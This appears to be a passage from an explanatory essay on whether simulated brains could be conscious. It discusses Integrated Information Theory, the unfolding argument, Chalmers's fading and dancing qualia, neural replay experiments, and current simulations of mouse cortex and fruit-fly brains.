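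IIT allows coarse units that combine many smaller parts over several updates. But Marshall and colleagues require each coarse unit to be integrated itself, so that a system can't count as unified when its parts are not. A coarse unit for P would have to include the machinery that calculates P's next value, and the same machinery is used for Q, R and S. They report that no coarser grouping gives the computer the target's cause-effect structure.

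The main dispute is over whether this requirement is justified. A functionalist can say that the four registers affect one another in the right pattern, and that it doesn't matter if the influence takes a shared route. IIT's proponents can say that the shared route is part of the causal structure, and that it is wrong to leave it out just because it doesn't appear in the target. Examining the computer more closely can't settle this, because both sides already agree on how it works.

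Tononi and Koch defend exclusion by arguing that counting overlapping systems separately would count the same causal effects several times. But we don't normally think that a wave stops existing because its water molecules already account for everything it does. They also appeal to the definiteness of experience. I can tell that my experience includes the book in front of me and leaves out my blood pressure, but I can't tell from this whether some smaller or larger system that overlaps with my brain has its own experience, because I wouldn't know about that experience if it did.

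Without exclusion, IIT would still imply that the hardware forms many small systems, each with little experience. But its proponents could no longer use those systems to rule out a further experience at the level of the simulated neurons. They would have to rely instead on their conditions for what counts as a coarse unit.

### Grids with a high Φ

In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, published in 2014, the computer scientist Aaronson objected to IIT because very simple systems can have an enormous Φ. One of his examples was a circuit that decodes Reed-Solomon codes, which correct errors on compact discs. Under IIT, a large enough version of this circuit would apparently be far more conscious than a human being.

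Tononi sent Aaronson a 14-page reply, "Why Scott should stare at a blank wall and reconsider (or, the conscious grid)", which Aaronson published with his own response in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. Tononi accepted that even a plain grid of identical logic gates, each connected to its neighbours, could be conscious if it were large enough.

A grid scores well because it can't be split in half without cutting many links. In a square grid of 1,000 by 1,000 gates, any division into two equal halves cuts at least 1,000 links. This number rises with the size of the grid, so a larger grid scores higher, even though its gates do nothing that anyone would call thinking. By contrast, a conventional computer that perfectly simulated a human brain would have almost no experience.

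Seeing a blank wall, Tononi's example, involves no thought or action, but the experience still has a rich spatial structure, since every part of the wall lies next to other parts. Parts of the cortex that deal with vision have grid-like connections. Albantakis describes later work in which proponents of IIT used small grids to explain why space feels extended. In this explanation, relations within a grid's cause-effect structure, such as one region including or touching another, correspond to relations between the places we see.

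This makes the conclusion about grids less arbitrary, but it doesn't show that a grid outside a brain feels anything. Aaronson's objection relies on the intuition that a sheet of logic gates can't be conscious, much as Searle relied on an intuition about water pipes. Such an intuition doesn't refute IIT, but it does mean that IIT needs stronger evidence, especially if another theory could explain the same facts about human brains without implying that grids are conscious.

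### A copy without feedback

Adrien Doerig and colleagues published a different objection in 2019, known as the unfolding argument. Any network with feedback can be replaced, for a limited time, by one without feedback that gives the same outputs. For example, an engineer can reproduce three steps of the two units that copied each other by building four pairs of units, one for the starting state and one for each later state. Each later pair takes its values from the pair before it. The last pair ends up in the same state as the original units would after three steps, but no signal travels backwards. Any outside input that arrives during the run goes to the pair for that moment.

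Unfolding a brain would require a copy of each of its 86 billion neurons for every millisecond of activity. An hour would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ artificial neurons, even if each could do the work of a real one. This is impractical, but the argument only requires that such a system be possible in principle. The unfolded system would answer every question as the brain would, including questions about what it was experiencing, but its Φ would be zero.

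Doerig and colleagues argue that this leaves IIT with a dilemma. Experiments on consciousness rely on what people report or do. If scientists accept the unfolded system's reports as evidence, IIT is false, because the system reports experiences that, according to IIT, it does not have. If they reject the reports because the system's Φ is zero, they are using the theory to decide which evidence to accept, so no report could count against the theory.

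Tononi and Koch had already accepted the first part of the argument. In 2015 they pointed out that a feedforward copy of a brain would be a "perfect" zombie, which behaves as we do but feels nothing. They concluded that there can be no ultimate Turing test for consciousness, since circuits with and without experience can produce the same behaviour. Albantakis adds that researchers can test theories of consciousness only on healthy adults who report their experiences. On this view, scientists should find out whether IIT is right about human brains before they apply it to machines.

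This is reasonable, and other sciences also extend well-tested theories to cases that nobody can observe. But it works only if the human evidence favours IIT over its rivals. If two theories agree about every change that a person could report, evidence from human reports cannot show which is right about a machine that gives the same reports but has a different causal structure.

Functionalists face a similar problem if, like Kanai and Ma, they think that a computation's internal steps matter as well as its outputs, because a lookup table would give the same reports as the right computation. Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, argues that many theories based on function, like theories based on causal structure, fail the requirements of being falsifiable and non-trivial. So the unfolding argument is a reason to doubt that behaviour can settle the dispute, but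 it doesn't show that functionalism is right.

### What experiments on people can test

A perfect simulation of a human brain would report experiences whether or not it had any. If its simulated eyes faced a red light, the calculated activity would spread through its visual areas to its speech areas, and the loudspeaker would produce the words "I see red." The simulation would also insist that it really did see red. Both IIT and functionalism predict these reports.

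IIT's proponents appeal to evolution to explain why the same words can be trusted from a person. A brain has limited room for neurons and connections, and an integrated network can do more with them than a set of separate modules. Tononi and Koch cite experiments in which simple simulated creatures evolved over 60,000 generations to find their way through mazes. Better-adapted creatures tended to have more integrated networks. This could explain why intelligence and experience go together in animals but not in computers, which engineers design under different limits. But the experiments aren't independent evidence that integration produces experience, because nobody knows whether the creatures felt anything.

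The best-known human evidence comes from the perturbational complexity index. Researchers send a magnetic pulse into the cortex, record the electrical response at the scalp, and measure how far a computer can compress the recording. In people who are awake or dreaming, the response is widespread and varied, so the recording compresses poorly. In deep sleep and under several anaesthetics, the response is local or repetitive. IIT inspired the index, which distinguishes conscious from unconscious people well. But the index doesn't measure Φ, and Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that many newer theories also claim to explain why consciousness needs activity that is both integrated and varied.

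The largest direct test of IIT so far is the Cogitate experiment, published in *Nature* in 2025. Supporters of IIT and of global neuronal workspace theory agreed on their predictions in advance, and independent teams ran the study. According to the workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the prefrontal cortex playing a central part. IIT's supporters expected the back of the cortex to be enough for consciousness.

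The teams showed 256 people clearly visible pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They recorded brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging, magnetoencephalography (which measures the magnetic fields that neurons produce) or electrodes implanted inside the skulls of epilepsy patients. The supporters of IIT predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would carry information about the picture, and would stay active and synchronized with one another for as long as it was visible.

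The results supported the first two predictions. Activity at the back of the brain carried information about what people saw, and some of it lasted as long as the picture did. But the researchers didn't find the predicted sustained synchronization, and that prediction was the one most closely tied to IIT's claim that connections within a network determine experience. Electrodes cover only a small part of each patient's brain, so they could have missed it, but the result still counts against the theory. The results were also a problem for the workspace theory, because its supporters had predicted a second burst of activity when the picture disappeared and the researchers found little sign of one.

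Scientific American notes that the two theories have opposite implications for machines. The experiment doesn't test these implications. All 256 participants had ordinary brains, and nobody calculated their Φ. A perfect simulation of a participant would reproduce the results, including the missing synchronization, and a simulated magnetic pulse would produce a simulated response with the normal complexity. These measurements describe the activity of the simulated neurons, whereas IIT's claim is about the transistors that run the simulation.

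The prediction about silent neurons would be a more distinctive test, and Albantakis reports that another collaboration is evaluating it. However, if disabling silent neurons left all other activity unchanged, it would also leave the person's speech and memory unchanged, so the person could never report a difference. If they did report one, some activity would have to have changed, and a functionalist could also use that change to explain the difference.

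Tononi and Koch suggest connecting an artificial circuit to one's own brain to see whether experience changes when the circuit becomes part of the conscious system. This would at least include the hardware in the experiment, but the same difficulty would arise if the circuit sent the brain exactly the signals the original neurons would have sent.

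## Replacing a brain's neurons one at a time

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, David Chalmers (1995) imagined silicon chips replacing a person's neurons one at a time and asked what would happen to the person's experience. Tononi and Koch suggested something similar twenty years later, when they proposed connecting an artificial circuit to one's own brain. Chalmers concluded that experience is an organizational invariant, so any system with the brain's causal organization would have the same experience. Kanai and Ma's preservation result needs a premise of this kind, and Chalmers's thought experiment is the best-known argument for it.

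### Fading and dancing qualia

Each chip has to do what its neuron did. It picks up the electrical and chemical signals that would have reached the neuron, calculates the response, and passes the same signals on to the neighbouring cells. Once chips have replaced two neighbouring neurons, a digital link can replace the chemistry between them. If other brain cells turn out to matter, chips replace those too. The first half of the argument is about whether any experience would remain:

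1. Suppose that a silicon copy of a person's brain, with the same causal organization, would have no experience.
2. Engineers could get from the brain to the copy by replacing one neuron at a time, keeping the organization the same at every stage. The person would go on saying and doing the same things.
3. Experience would have to disappear somewhere along the way, either suddenly or gradually.
4. If it disappeared suddenly, replacing one neuron, or even a few molecules, would wipe out a rich experience. Chalmers thinks this very unlikely, because no known fundamental law of nature contains such a jump.
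5. If it faded gradually, someone halfway along would have faint experiences but describe them as vivid.
6. A rational person could not be so wrong about their own experience, so the copy must have experience after all.

Chalmers calls the person halfway through the replacement Joe and imagines him at a basketball game. The original person sees bright red and yellow uniforms and has a throbbing headache. Joe sees pale pink and feels only a twinge, but he still talks about the bright colours and complains about his head. He can still tell shades apart and describe what he sees, unlike someone falling asleep, who loses these abilities as their experience fades.

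Even if this argument works, the copy might see blue where the original sees red. Chalmers uses a second version to rule that out:

1. Suppose that the silicon copy would see blue where the person sees red.
2. Divide the replacement into ten equal stages. Ten unnoticeable changes can't add up to the difference between red and blue, so at least one stage must make a noticeable difference.
3. Install the silicon circuit for that stage next to the neurons it copies, with a switch that connects one or the other to the rest of the brain.
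4. Flip the switch back and forth while the person looks at an apple. The colour they experience "dances" between red and something noticeably bluer.
5. The rest of the brain receives the same signals either way, so the person never hesitates or thinks that anything has changed.
6. It is extremely implausible that an attentive, rational person would miss such a change, so the copy must see red too.

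This argument doesn't rule out a copy that sees a very slightly darker red, because the change at each stage might be too small to notice. Chalmers accepts this exception as harmless. He concludes that, given the actual laws of nature, the right organization is enough for experience, but he doesn't claim to have proved that fading or dancing qualia are logically impossible.

Step 4 of the first argument is weaker than it looks. IIT already allows sudden changes in consciousness, such as the split that Tononi and Koch predict when the fibres between the brain's hemispheres weaken. The underlying quantities change smoothly, but a small change in them can alter which system has the highest Φ. Someone who accepts IIT therefore has a reason to expect a jump. But the theory has other implications, such as that some grids are conscious, which may make it an unattractive way to avoid Chalmers's conclusion.

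### Whether a subject could be so wrong

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle imagines a patient whose experience shrinks as their neurons are replaced, while their behaviour stays the same. Doctors hold up a red object, and the patient wants to cry out, "I can't see anything. I'm going totally blind," but hears their own voice calmly reporting a red object. In this version, the patient is right about their experience but has lost control of what they say.

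Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain could correspond to the new thought, "I'm going blind". The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done without the operation, and the chips are doing what the missing neurons would have done. Without the operation, this same activity would have supported thoughts about a basketball game.

This is a good reply to Searle's story about a horrified patient, but it doesn't rule out that the patient's experience could shrink without the patient noticing. Chalmers says this would separate experience from judgement to a degree we never see in healthy people.

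Some people do misjudge their own experience badly. After damage to the visual areas of the brain, a few patients are blind but insist that they can see, a condition called Anton's syndrome. Chalmers answers that these patients' judgement is impaired, whereas Joe reasons as well as anyone. He claims only that a rational subject with unimpaired judgement couldn't be so mistaken.

But a person can reason perfectly and still be wrong if they lack information. The parts of Joe's brain that form judgements receive the same signals that healthy visual neurons would have sent. If experience depends on something in the visual cortex besides the signals it sends out, those parts can't detect its absence. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, makes a similar objection to the switching experiment. He argues that if the front of the brain receives the same signals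 after the switch, it isn't absurd to suppose that introspection would miss a real change.

Chalmers can answer that he claimed only that fading and dancing qualia were much less plausible than the alternative, not that they were contradictory. His reason is that healthy people's judgements about their experience are generally accurate. However, all of those people have ordinary brains, in which experience and organization have always occurred together. Their accuracy is weak evidence about what would happen if someone replaced the brain's material and kept its organization.

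Chalmers's argument may also be circular. Someone who doubts that the finished copy is conscious already refuses to accept its sincere reports of bright colours, and Joe gives the same reports for the same functional reasons. Chalmers needs to explain why Joe's reports deserve more trust without assuming that the right organization guarantees experience.

Carrying out the experiment wouldn't settle the disagreement, because Chalmers and his opponents predict the same report. Chalmers says he already knows he would report that the apple stayed red, and he thinks this result would be hard to dispute seriously.

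He also argues against people who think material matters by pointing out that the molecules in a living brain change constantly while its functions stay the same. If experience depended on such details, our own qualia might be dancing all the time without our noticing. This is a problem for anyone who thinks the exact molecules matter, but less so for a biological naturalist, who can say that the brain's living processes continue while individual molecules come and go, whereas a chip would end those processes.

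### What a replacement part has to copy

Lerchner makes this kind of objection. He thinks that replacing a neuron with a part that copies only its firing profile removes the physical processes that experience is made of, so experience would disappear as more neurons were replaced, even if the person kept talking normally.

Whether this is an objection to Chalmers depends on what the replacement part leaves out. If it omits the chemicals that a neuron releases, it changes the causal organization, as the artificial heart does, and the principle doesn't apply. Chalmers gives his own chips chemical outputs. If Lerchner means processes inside the neuron that make no difference to anything outside it, the principle does apply. But then he has to accept that Joe could lose most of his experience without being able to think that he had. He could accept this, so Chalmers's argument doesn't refute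 Lerchner's view.

Seth doubts that a perfect replacement is possible. His *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. The introduction to Alex O'Connor's interview with him, *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, gives the example that some neurons interact specifically with metabolism, the chemistry that keeps cells alive. A complete simulation of the brain would therefore have to include metabolism, because copying only the electrical signals would miss part of what those neurons do.

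Chalmers considers the possibility that no silicon part could do a neuron's job. He replies that there would then be no silicon system with the brain's organization, so the question of whether such a system has experience wouldn't arise. He thinks a purely practical obstacle, such as a lack of room in the skull, wouldn't affect the principle.

This protects the principle but makes it less useful to anyone who wants to build a conscious machine. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, points out that organizational invariance is compatible with the hypothesis that only neurons, glia and similar materials can have the required organization. Chalmers and Seth could therefore both be right, since experience might depend only on organization even if living tissue alone can have that organization.

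How serious Seth's doubt is depends on how closely a chip must copy its neuron. No two neurons are identical, and a person survives the loss of many of them, so the chip probably doesn't have to be an exact match to keep the person's behaviour and abilities much the same. But Chalmers's argument is strongest when the match is perfect, because only a perfect match gives the rest of the brain no sign of a change. With an imperfect chip, the person might notice something or behave slightly differently, and opponents could attribute any loss of experience to the mismatch.

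### From many chips to one program

A brain made of chips differs from the usual kind of brain simulation. It has billions of separate parts that send physical signals to their neighbours, while the usual simulation is a single program that stores every neuron's state in memory and updates it using shared processors. Schilling and Krauss (2026), in *Can artificial systems become conscious?*, write that people often conflate the question of whether consciousness could survive replacing neurons with chips with the question of whether it could survive simulation in a program. They think it could survive both, but they argue for simulation mainly from the idea that consciousness depends on a closed loop between a cognitive system, a body and an environment, all of which could be virtual.

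Chalmers imagines replacing each neuron with a tiny person who receives signals and sends out the right response. One person then takes over the work of two neurons, keeping a written record of the state of each, and the merging continues until a single person does everything using a huge stack of records. This is close to Searle's Chinese room, but Chalmers thinks experience would remain as long as the marks on paper preserved the brain's causal organization. The experience would belong to the whole system, not to the person keeping the records.

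The weak point is the claim that doubling up preserves the organization. Beforehand, one part's state affects another through a dedicated link, whereas afterwards every influence passes through the same worker, much as it passes through shared components in the 117-unit computer. Chalmers thinks the pattern of dependence among the recorded states is what counts, while proponents of IIT think the physical route matters. Kanai and Ma leave the case of ordinary stored-program computers open, saying it depends on whether the hardware and the virtual system running on it have the relevant organization in their own right.

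Someone can therefore consistently accept that a brain of chips would be conscious and deny that a program would be. They might think, for example, that experience requires many parts acting on one another at the same time. They would still face a version of Chalmers's question, because the subject would give the same reports throughout the doubling up. If they accepted the chips only because Joe couldn't be so wrong, they would need to explain why the same reasoning fails here. They wouldn't need to explain this if they accepted the chips because the parts physically affect one another as neurons do.

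Doubling up also affects speed. Suppose that the program updates 86 billion neurons every millisecond of simulated time, and that a single 3-gigahertz processor could update one neuron per clock cycle. It would then need

(86 × 10⁹ × 1,000) ÷ (3 × 10⁹) ≈ 29,000 seconds,

or about eight hours, for one second of brain activity. Nobody could connect such a slow system to a normal body or exchange its circuits with those of a living brain. Chalmers suggests running the switching experiment on a slowed-down version of the original system instead. He admits that this leaves open whether a change of speed could itself alter experience, but he thinks it would be arbitrary if speed could do so when nothing else could.

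### Playing a brain's activity back to it

Chalmers keeps the causal relations between neurons and changes the material. The neuroscientists Gidon, Aru and Larkum do the reverse in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?* (2022). They develop an idea from Arnold Zuboff's 1981 story *The Story of a Brain*, and begin with a participant who sees a green light and presses a button. Equipment records every action potential (the electrical pulse with which a neuron signals) in her brain.

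In the first step, the equipment plays the recording back into the same neurons. It uses a voltage clamp, an amplifier that injects the current needed to hold a neuron at a chosen voltage. If neuron *a* originally made neuron *b* fire, both fire at the same times during the replay, but the equipment causes both pulses. The participant presses the button again because the neurons that control her finger fire too, which leaves the question of whether she sees green.

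In the second step, light switches off modified receptors at the synapses, so that no neuron can influence another. The firing stays the same because the equipment already controls it. In the third step, surgeons cut out the visual cortex, keep it alive and move it away from the rest of the brain. The replay continues in both parts. If she still sees green, they could go on cutting until each neuron was in its own dish.

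| When the experience of green ends | What this answer implies |
|---|---|
| When the replay begins | The same firing can occur with or without experience, so it matters what makes the neurons fire |
| When the synapses stop working | Chemical events at the synapses matter in themselves, even when they have no effect on firing |
| When surgeons cut out or move the visual cortex | The brain's physical layout matters, as it would if experience depended on electric fields |
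| Never | Scattered neurons that don't affect one another can together have an experience |

If neurons in separate dishes need only fire at the right times, as the last answer holds, it is unclear why they must come from the same person. With billions of people alive, some neuron is firing at any moment. An observer could therefore pick out neurons that match the firing pattern for almost any experience, much as Putnam argued that one could find any computation in a rock.

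Gidon and colleagues argue that several theories of consciousness nevertheless imply this answer unless their supporters add something. Recurrent processing theory, for example, links experience to feedback between brain areas. If feedback matters only because it makes certain neurons fire, a replay can make them fire without it. IIT implies the first answer, because the neurons no longer determine one another's states during the replay. Searle's appeal to the brain's causal powers is too vague to settle the question.

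Replay also gives another way to compare experience with rain and sums. Gidon and colleagues point out that if equipment replayed the recorded activity of every muscle cell in a heart, the heart would still pump blood. A simulated heart pumps no blood. Addition, by contrast, survives simulation but not replay. A simulated cash register adds, but if a motor turned a real register's wheels to the positions they reached in an earlier sum, the register would show the right total without adding anything. So someone who thinks experience is a physical product of neural firing should expect it to survive replay but not simulation, while someone who thinks it consists in a computation should expect the opposite. According to IIT, it would survive neither replay nor simulation on an ordinary computer.

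The answer would also matter in practice. If experience survives, replaying the brain activity of an animal in agony would make it suffer again; otherwise the animal would show every sign of pain but feel nothing. Nobody can do the experiment yet. The largest electrode array that Gidon and colleagues mention has 65,536 channels, less than one for every million neurons in a human brain. Even in a complete replay, the participant would press the same button whether or not they saw green, so the button press wouldn't show whether the experience had survived.

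### A clamp that injects no current

Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025), in *Does neural computation feel like something?*, focus on computational functionalism. They simulated a network of five neurons with two inputs. A green light activated both inputs and made all five neurons fire, while a red or blue light activated only one input and made a single neuron fire. They use the network to stand in for whatever computation a functionalist thinks is enough for experience, and don't claim that five neurons could be conscious.

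They recorded the network's response to green and replayed it through a simulated voltage clamp, which compares each neuron's voltage with the recording and injects current only to correct a difference. When they showed the network a red light during the replay, the clamp supplied the missing input and all five neurons fired. When they showed it a green light, the neurons already matched the recording, so the clamp injected no current and the neurons affected one another exactly as they would have with the clamp switched off.

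Even so, the clamp had removed the network's ability to respond differently to red and blue. Gidon and colleagues call it a "counterfactual eraser" because it eliminates what the network would have done with other inputs without changing what it actually does. If carrying out a computation requires the right responses to other inputs, the network no longer carries it out. A functionalist then seems forced to say that an idle device can change or end experience.

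This is Maudlin's problem in reverse. He added idle parts that gave a machine the right responses to other inputs, and the clamp is an idle part that removes those responses. Functionalists can't easily avoid this by dropping the requirement that a system respond correctly to other inputs, since they need it to rule out rocks and playback devices. IIT has the same consequence, as Gidon and colleagues acknowledge, because restricting what the neurons could do greatly reduces Φ. They don't regard this as a formal objection to IIT, because the theory identifies experience with what a system is rather than what it is doing.

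Chalmers would find it especially hard to accept that the idle clamp removes experience. If it did, someone could switch the clamp on and off while the participant looked at a green light, and her experience would come and go. She could never notice, because every neuron would behave the same way whether the clamp was on or off. Chalmers could keep his principle by saying that the clamp changes the brain's organization. But he would then have to give up the claim that an attentive person would notice such a large change, or explain why the claim applies to silicon circuits and not to clamps.

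A better reply for functionalists is that the clamp hides the neurons' abilities without removing them. A fragile glass is still fragile when packed in foam. Neurons under an idle clamp still have the ability to respond differently to red, although the clamp would override that response. And when the light is green, the neurons' own interactions produce all of their activity. A functionalist can therefore say that the participant still sees green under the idle clamp but not during a replay that drives the neurons from outside.

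This reply depends on treating the clamp as outside the brain. That seems natural for an amplifier on a laboratory bench, but less natural if engineers built a tiny clamp into every neuron's membrane. Ma and Kanai have no rule by which a system fixes its own boundary, so functionalists still need a reason to count the neurons as part of the computation but not the clamps.

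## What current brain simulations compute

The neurons in existing brain simulations do much less than Chalmers's imaginary chips, which do everything a neuron does that affects the cells around it. Most of these simulations use one of two kinds of neuron model, which differ in how much of the cell they include.

### A neuron with one voltage

The simpler kind is the leaky integrate-and-fire model. It describes a neuron by a single voltage, V, across its membrane:

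τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + RI

V_rest is the voltage the neuron returns to without input. I is the current from other neurons, R is the membrane's resistance, and RI is how far a steady current would eventually raise the voltage. The term −(V − V_rest) is the leak, which pulls the voltage back towards rest, and τ determines how fast the voltage changes. When V reaches a fixed threshold, the program records a spike, which represents an action potential, and resets V.

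Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used this model to simulate a fruit fly's brain. They set the resting voltage at −52 millivolts (mV), the threshold at −45 mV and τ at 20 milliseconds. Suppose that one of these neurons starts at rest and receives a steady input with an RI of 10 mV, and that the program moves forward one millisecond at a time. After 23 steps, V has reached −45.07 mV. In the next step it changes by

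(1/20) × (−(−45.07 + 52) + 10) ≈ 0.15 mV

which takes it to −44.92 mV, just past the threshold, so the neuron fires. The program puts V back to −52 mV, holds it there for 2.2 milliseconds, and passes the signal on to other neurons after a delay of 1.8 milliseconds. If RI had been 6 mV, the voltage would have levelled off at −46 mV and the neuron would never have fired.

The programmer writes the spike into this model as a rule. The equation does not produce the sudden rise and fall of voltage that makes up a real action potential.

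### A neuron with hundreds of compartments

In a living neuron the voltage also differs from one part of a branch to the next. A many-compartment model therefore divides the cell into short segments and gives each one its own equation:

C dV/dt = −Σ gₖ(V − Eₖ) + current from neighbouring segments + current from synapses

C is how much charge it takes to change the segment's voltage by one unit. Each k stands for one type of ion channel, a pore in the membrane that lets through particular charged atoms, such as sodium or potassium. gₖ measures how easily current flows through the open channels of that type, and Eₖ is the voltage at which this current stops.

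Many channels open and close in response to voltage, so gₖ keeps changing too. In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out how this produces a spike, using experiments on the giant nerve fibre of the squid. With values close to theirs, if V is −50 mV and 1% of the sodium channels are open, the sodium current alone raises the voltage by about 1.2 mV in a hundredth of a millisecond. The higher voltage opens more sodium channels, which let in more current, so the voltage shoots up without any rule about a threshold, until the sodium channels close and potassium flows out.

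Nobody has measured the density of every type of channel along every branch of a neuron, so Isbister, Ecker and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry*, used an evolutionary algorithm to choose the densities. The algorithm repeatedly varies the densities and keeps the versions that behave electrically most like recorded cells. The team then discarded any model neuron that differed from the recordings by more than two standard deviations on average.

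| | Integrate-and-fire neuron | Many-compartment neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | One voltage and the total input from synapses | The voltage in each compartment, how many channels are open, and the input at each synapse |
| Fixed parameters | Resting voltage, threshold, delays, strength of each connection | Shape of the cell, density of each type of channel, position and maximum strength of synapses |
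| Usually absent | Shape, ion channels, neuromodulators, plasticity, metabolism | Neuromodulators, plasticity, gene activity, metabolism |

Neuromodulators are chemicals, such as dopamine, that change how neurons respond to other signals. Plasticity is the lasting change in connections that makes learning possible. If a program fixes the strength of a synapse that would change in a living brain, past activity can no longer affect that strength. The simulation then lacks part of the brain's causal organization, even if its activity looks right for the second or two it covers.

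### Simulating the cortex of rats and mice

The best-known early many-compartment simulation came from the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland. Its founder, Henry Markram, announced in 2009 that he would build a digital human brain within ten years, but *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (2015) described a simulation of 0.29 cubic millimetres of a young rat's cortex. *In silico voltage-sensitive dye imaging reveals the emergent dynamics of cortical populations* later gave the size of this column as 31,346 neurons and about 37 million synapses. An algorithm placed the neurons and wired them together using statistics from a limited number of experiments, rather than connections traced in a real rat.

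Isbister and colleagues' successor model is about 140 times larger, with 4.2 million neurons and 13.2 billion synapses. Models like this run slowly. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, report that a Blue Brain simulation of 10 million neurons took more than eight hours to calculate one second of activity, about 30,000 times slower than a brain. The simulation used 270 kilowatts, while they estimate that a human brain uses 12 watts.

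In November 2025, a team from Japan and the Allen Institute in Seattle presented a simulation of the whole mouse cortex at a supercomputing conference. It had 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, according to the University of Electro-Communications (2025), where the lead researchers work. The team ran it on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. According to GeekWire, each neuron had hundreds of compartments, and simulating one second of activity took no more than 32 seconds.

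This is about 900 times faster than the Blue Brain run, relative to biological time. Much of the gain came from the hardware, since Fugaku can do over 200 times as many operations per second as Blue Brain's computer. The neurons were also simplified, despite having hundreds of compartments. According to Neulite's *Specifications and Limitations*, the documentation for the simulation software, the main ion channels are only around the cell body, a simplified artificial axon (the neuron's output fibre) replaces the real one, and the software chooses each synapse's exact position at random.

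The software supports only a constant current as input, so the simulated cortex couldn't receive a changing pattern of spikes from eyes or whiskers. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes its activity as a resting state. The main test the project passed was computational. Anton Arkhipov, a researcher on the project, told GeekWire that running a model "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate", and that this one lacks plasticity and neuromodulators. He thinks a similar simulation of a macaque's brain, with about 6 billion neurons, would fit on Fugaku.

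### Simulating a fruit fly's brain

Shiu and colleagues built their model from a connectome, a complete wiring diagram that other researchers had reconstructed from electron microscope images of one fly's brain. The model has 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synaptic connections. One neuron's influence on another depends only on how many synapses connect them and on whether the first neuron excites or inhibits, which software had predicted from the images. The team adjusted only one number, the strength of one synapse, setting it to 0.275 mV. With their equations, about 160 excitatory synapses must act at once to make a resting neuron fire.

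To test the model, the researchers switched on the simulated neurons that detect sugar and looked at a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube. The motor neuron fired in every run. When they shuffled the strengths of the connections at random, it fired in only one run out of 100. The response therefore depends on the fly's particular wiring and not just on the number of strong and weak connections.

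The team also tested the model's predictions in living flies. They modified 106 types of neuron to fire in response to light, activated one type at a time, and watched whether the flies extended the proboscis. The model had predicted that 11 of these types would cause extension, and 10 did. Of the 95 types predicted to have no effect, four caused extension.

The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But guessing "no effect" every time would have been right 87% of the time, because only 14 types extended the proboscis. Of the 164 predictions the team could check in total, 91% agreed with experiments. Without the light experiment, this falls to 84%.

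The more impressive results are the ones that were hard to guess. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. From these counts, one would expect both groups to activate the grooming neuron, but in the simulation only the first did so strongly. Experiments on flies gave the same result. In the model, the second group also excites three neurons that inhibit the grooming neuron, and when the team silenced those three, the second group activated the grooming neuron too. The team has not yet tested this explanation in flies.

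Some of the model's failures may come from what it leaves out. One type of neuron, called Phantom, extends the proboscis in a living fly but not in the model. The team suspects that Phantom works by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. In the model every neuron is silent until it receives input, so there was no ongoing inhibition for Phantom to remove. The model also missed the role of a type called Usnea. Blocking a gene that flies need to make neuropeptides, a kind of chemical messenger, had the same effect as silencing Usnea, which suggests that Usnea relies on neuropeptides, which the model does not include.

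### Giving the simulated fly a body

In March 2026, Eon Systems connected this brain model to a simulated body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's announcement. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* repeated a claim that the brain model had predicted behaviour with 95% accuracy, a figure that probably comes from the experiment with 106 types of neuron. Nobody has published the combined system in a peer-reviewed journal.

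Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. Shiu, who now works at Eon, was part of the team. The body has 87 joints and moves in a physics simulator. When simulated dust settles on the antennae, the program activates the touch neurons, calculates the brain's response, and checks whether neurons that trigger grooming are firing. If they are, the forelegs start to clean the antennae. The program runs the brain and then the body for 15 milliseconds at a time, and the body's movements change what the senses detect in the next round.

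Separate controllers, which their developers trained to imitate real flies, control the individual leg joints during walking. The brain model sends them only commands such as how fast to go and when to turn. It does this through a handful of neurons, whereas a real fly has more than 1,000 that carry signals from the brain towards the body. Eon's researchers chose by hand how strongly a given firing rate should turn the fly. They also connected a model of the visual system, but they call its activity somewhat "decorative" because it has little influence on behaviour.

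The realistic walk is no evidence for the brain model, since someone with a joystick could produce the same walk with the same controllers. The order of events is better evidence, because the brain model helps to determine when the fly turns, stops to groom or starts to feed. A good test would be to shuffle the connections, as Shiu and colleagues did, and see whether the behaviour is disrupted. Eon says its results don't prove that wiring alone is enough to reproduce everything a fly does.

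### What nobody has measured

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses "emulation" for a model that has the same internal causal dynamics as a brain at some chosen level of detail. It uses "simulation" more narrowly than is usual, for a model that only needs to match the brain's outputs. By this definition, a language model trained on someone's diary would simulate the writer. If asked for a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the language model would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would contain the memory or report that there was none.

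When existing brain models were rated on ten features, none scored highly on all of them. A major obstacle is that electron microscopes show where synapses are but very little about which receptors or ion channels they contain. Researchers need this information to work out how strong a synapse is or how easily a neuron fires. The fly model instead gives every synapse the same strength.

Recordings of activity could fill some of these gaps, but nobody has recorded every spike from even 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain. In mice, the largest recordings cover about a million neurons, roughly 1% of the brain, and the method is too slow to pick out many individual spikes. Sensors exist for only a small fraction of the hundreds of neuromodulators. Few animals have had both their wiring mapped and their activity recorded. Even then, recordings alone often aren't enough to determine a model's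 parameters, so researchers also need to stimulate or silence particular cells and see how the others respond.

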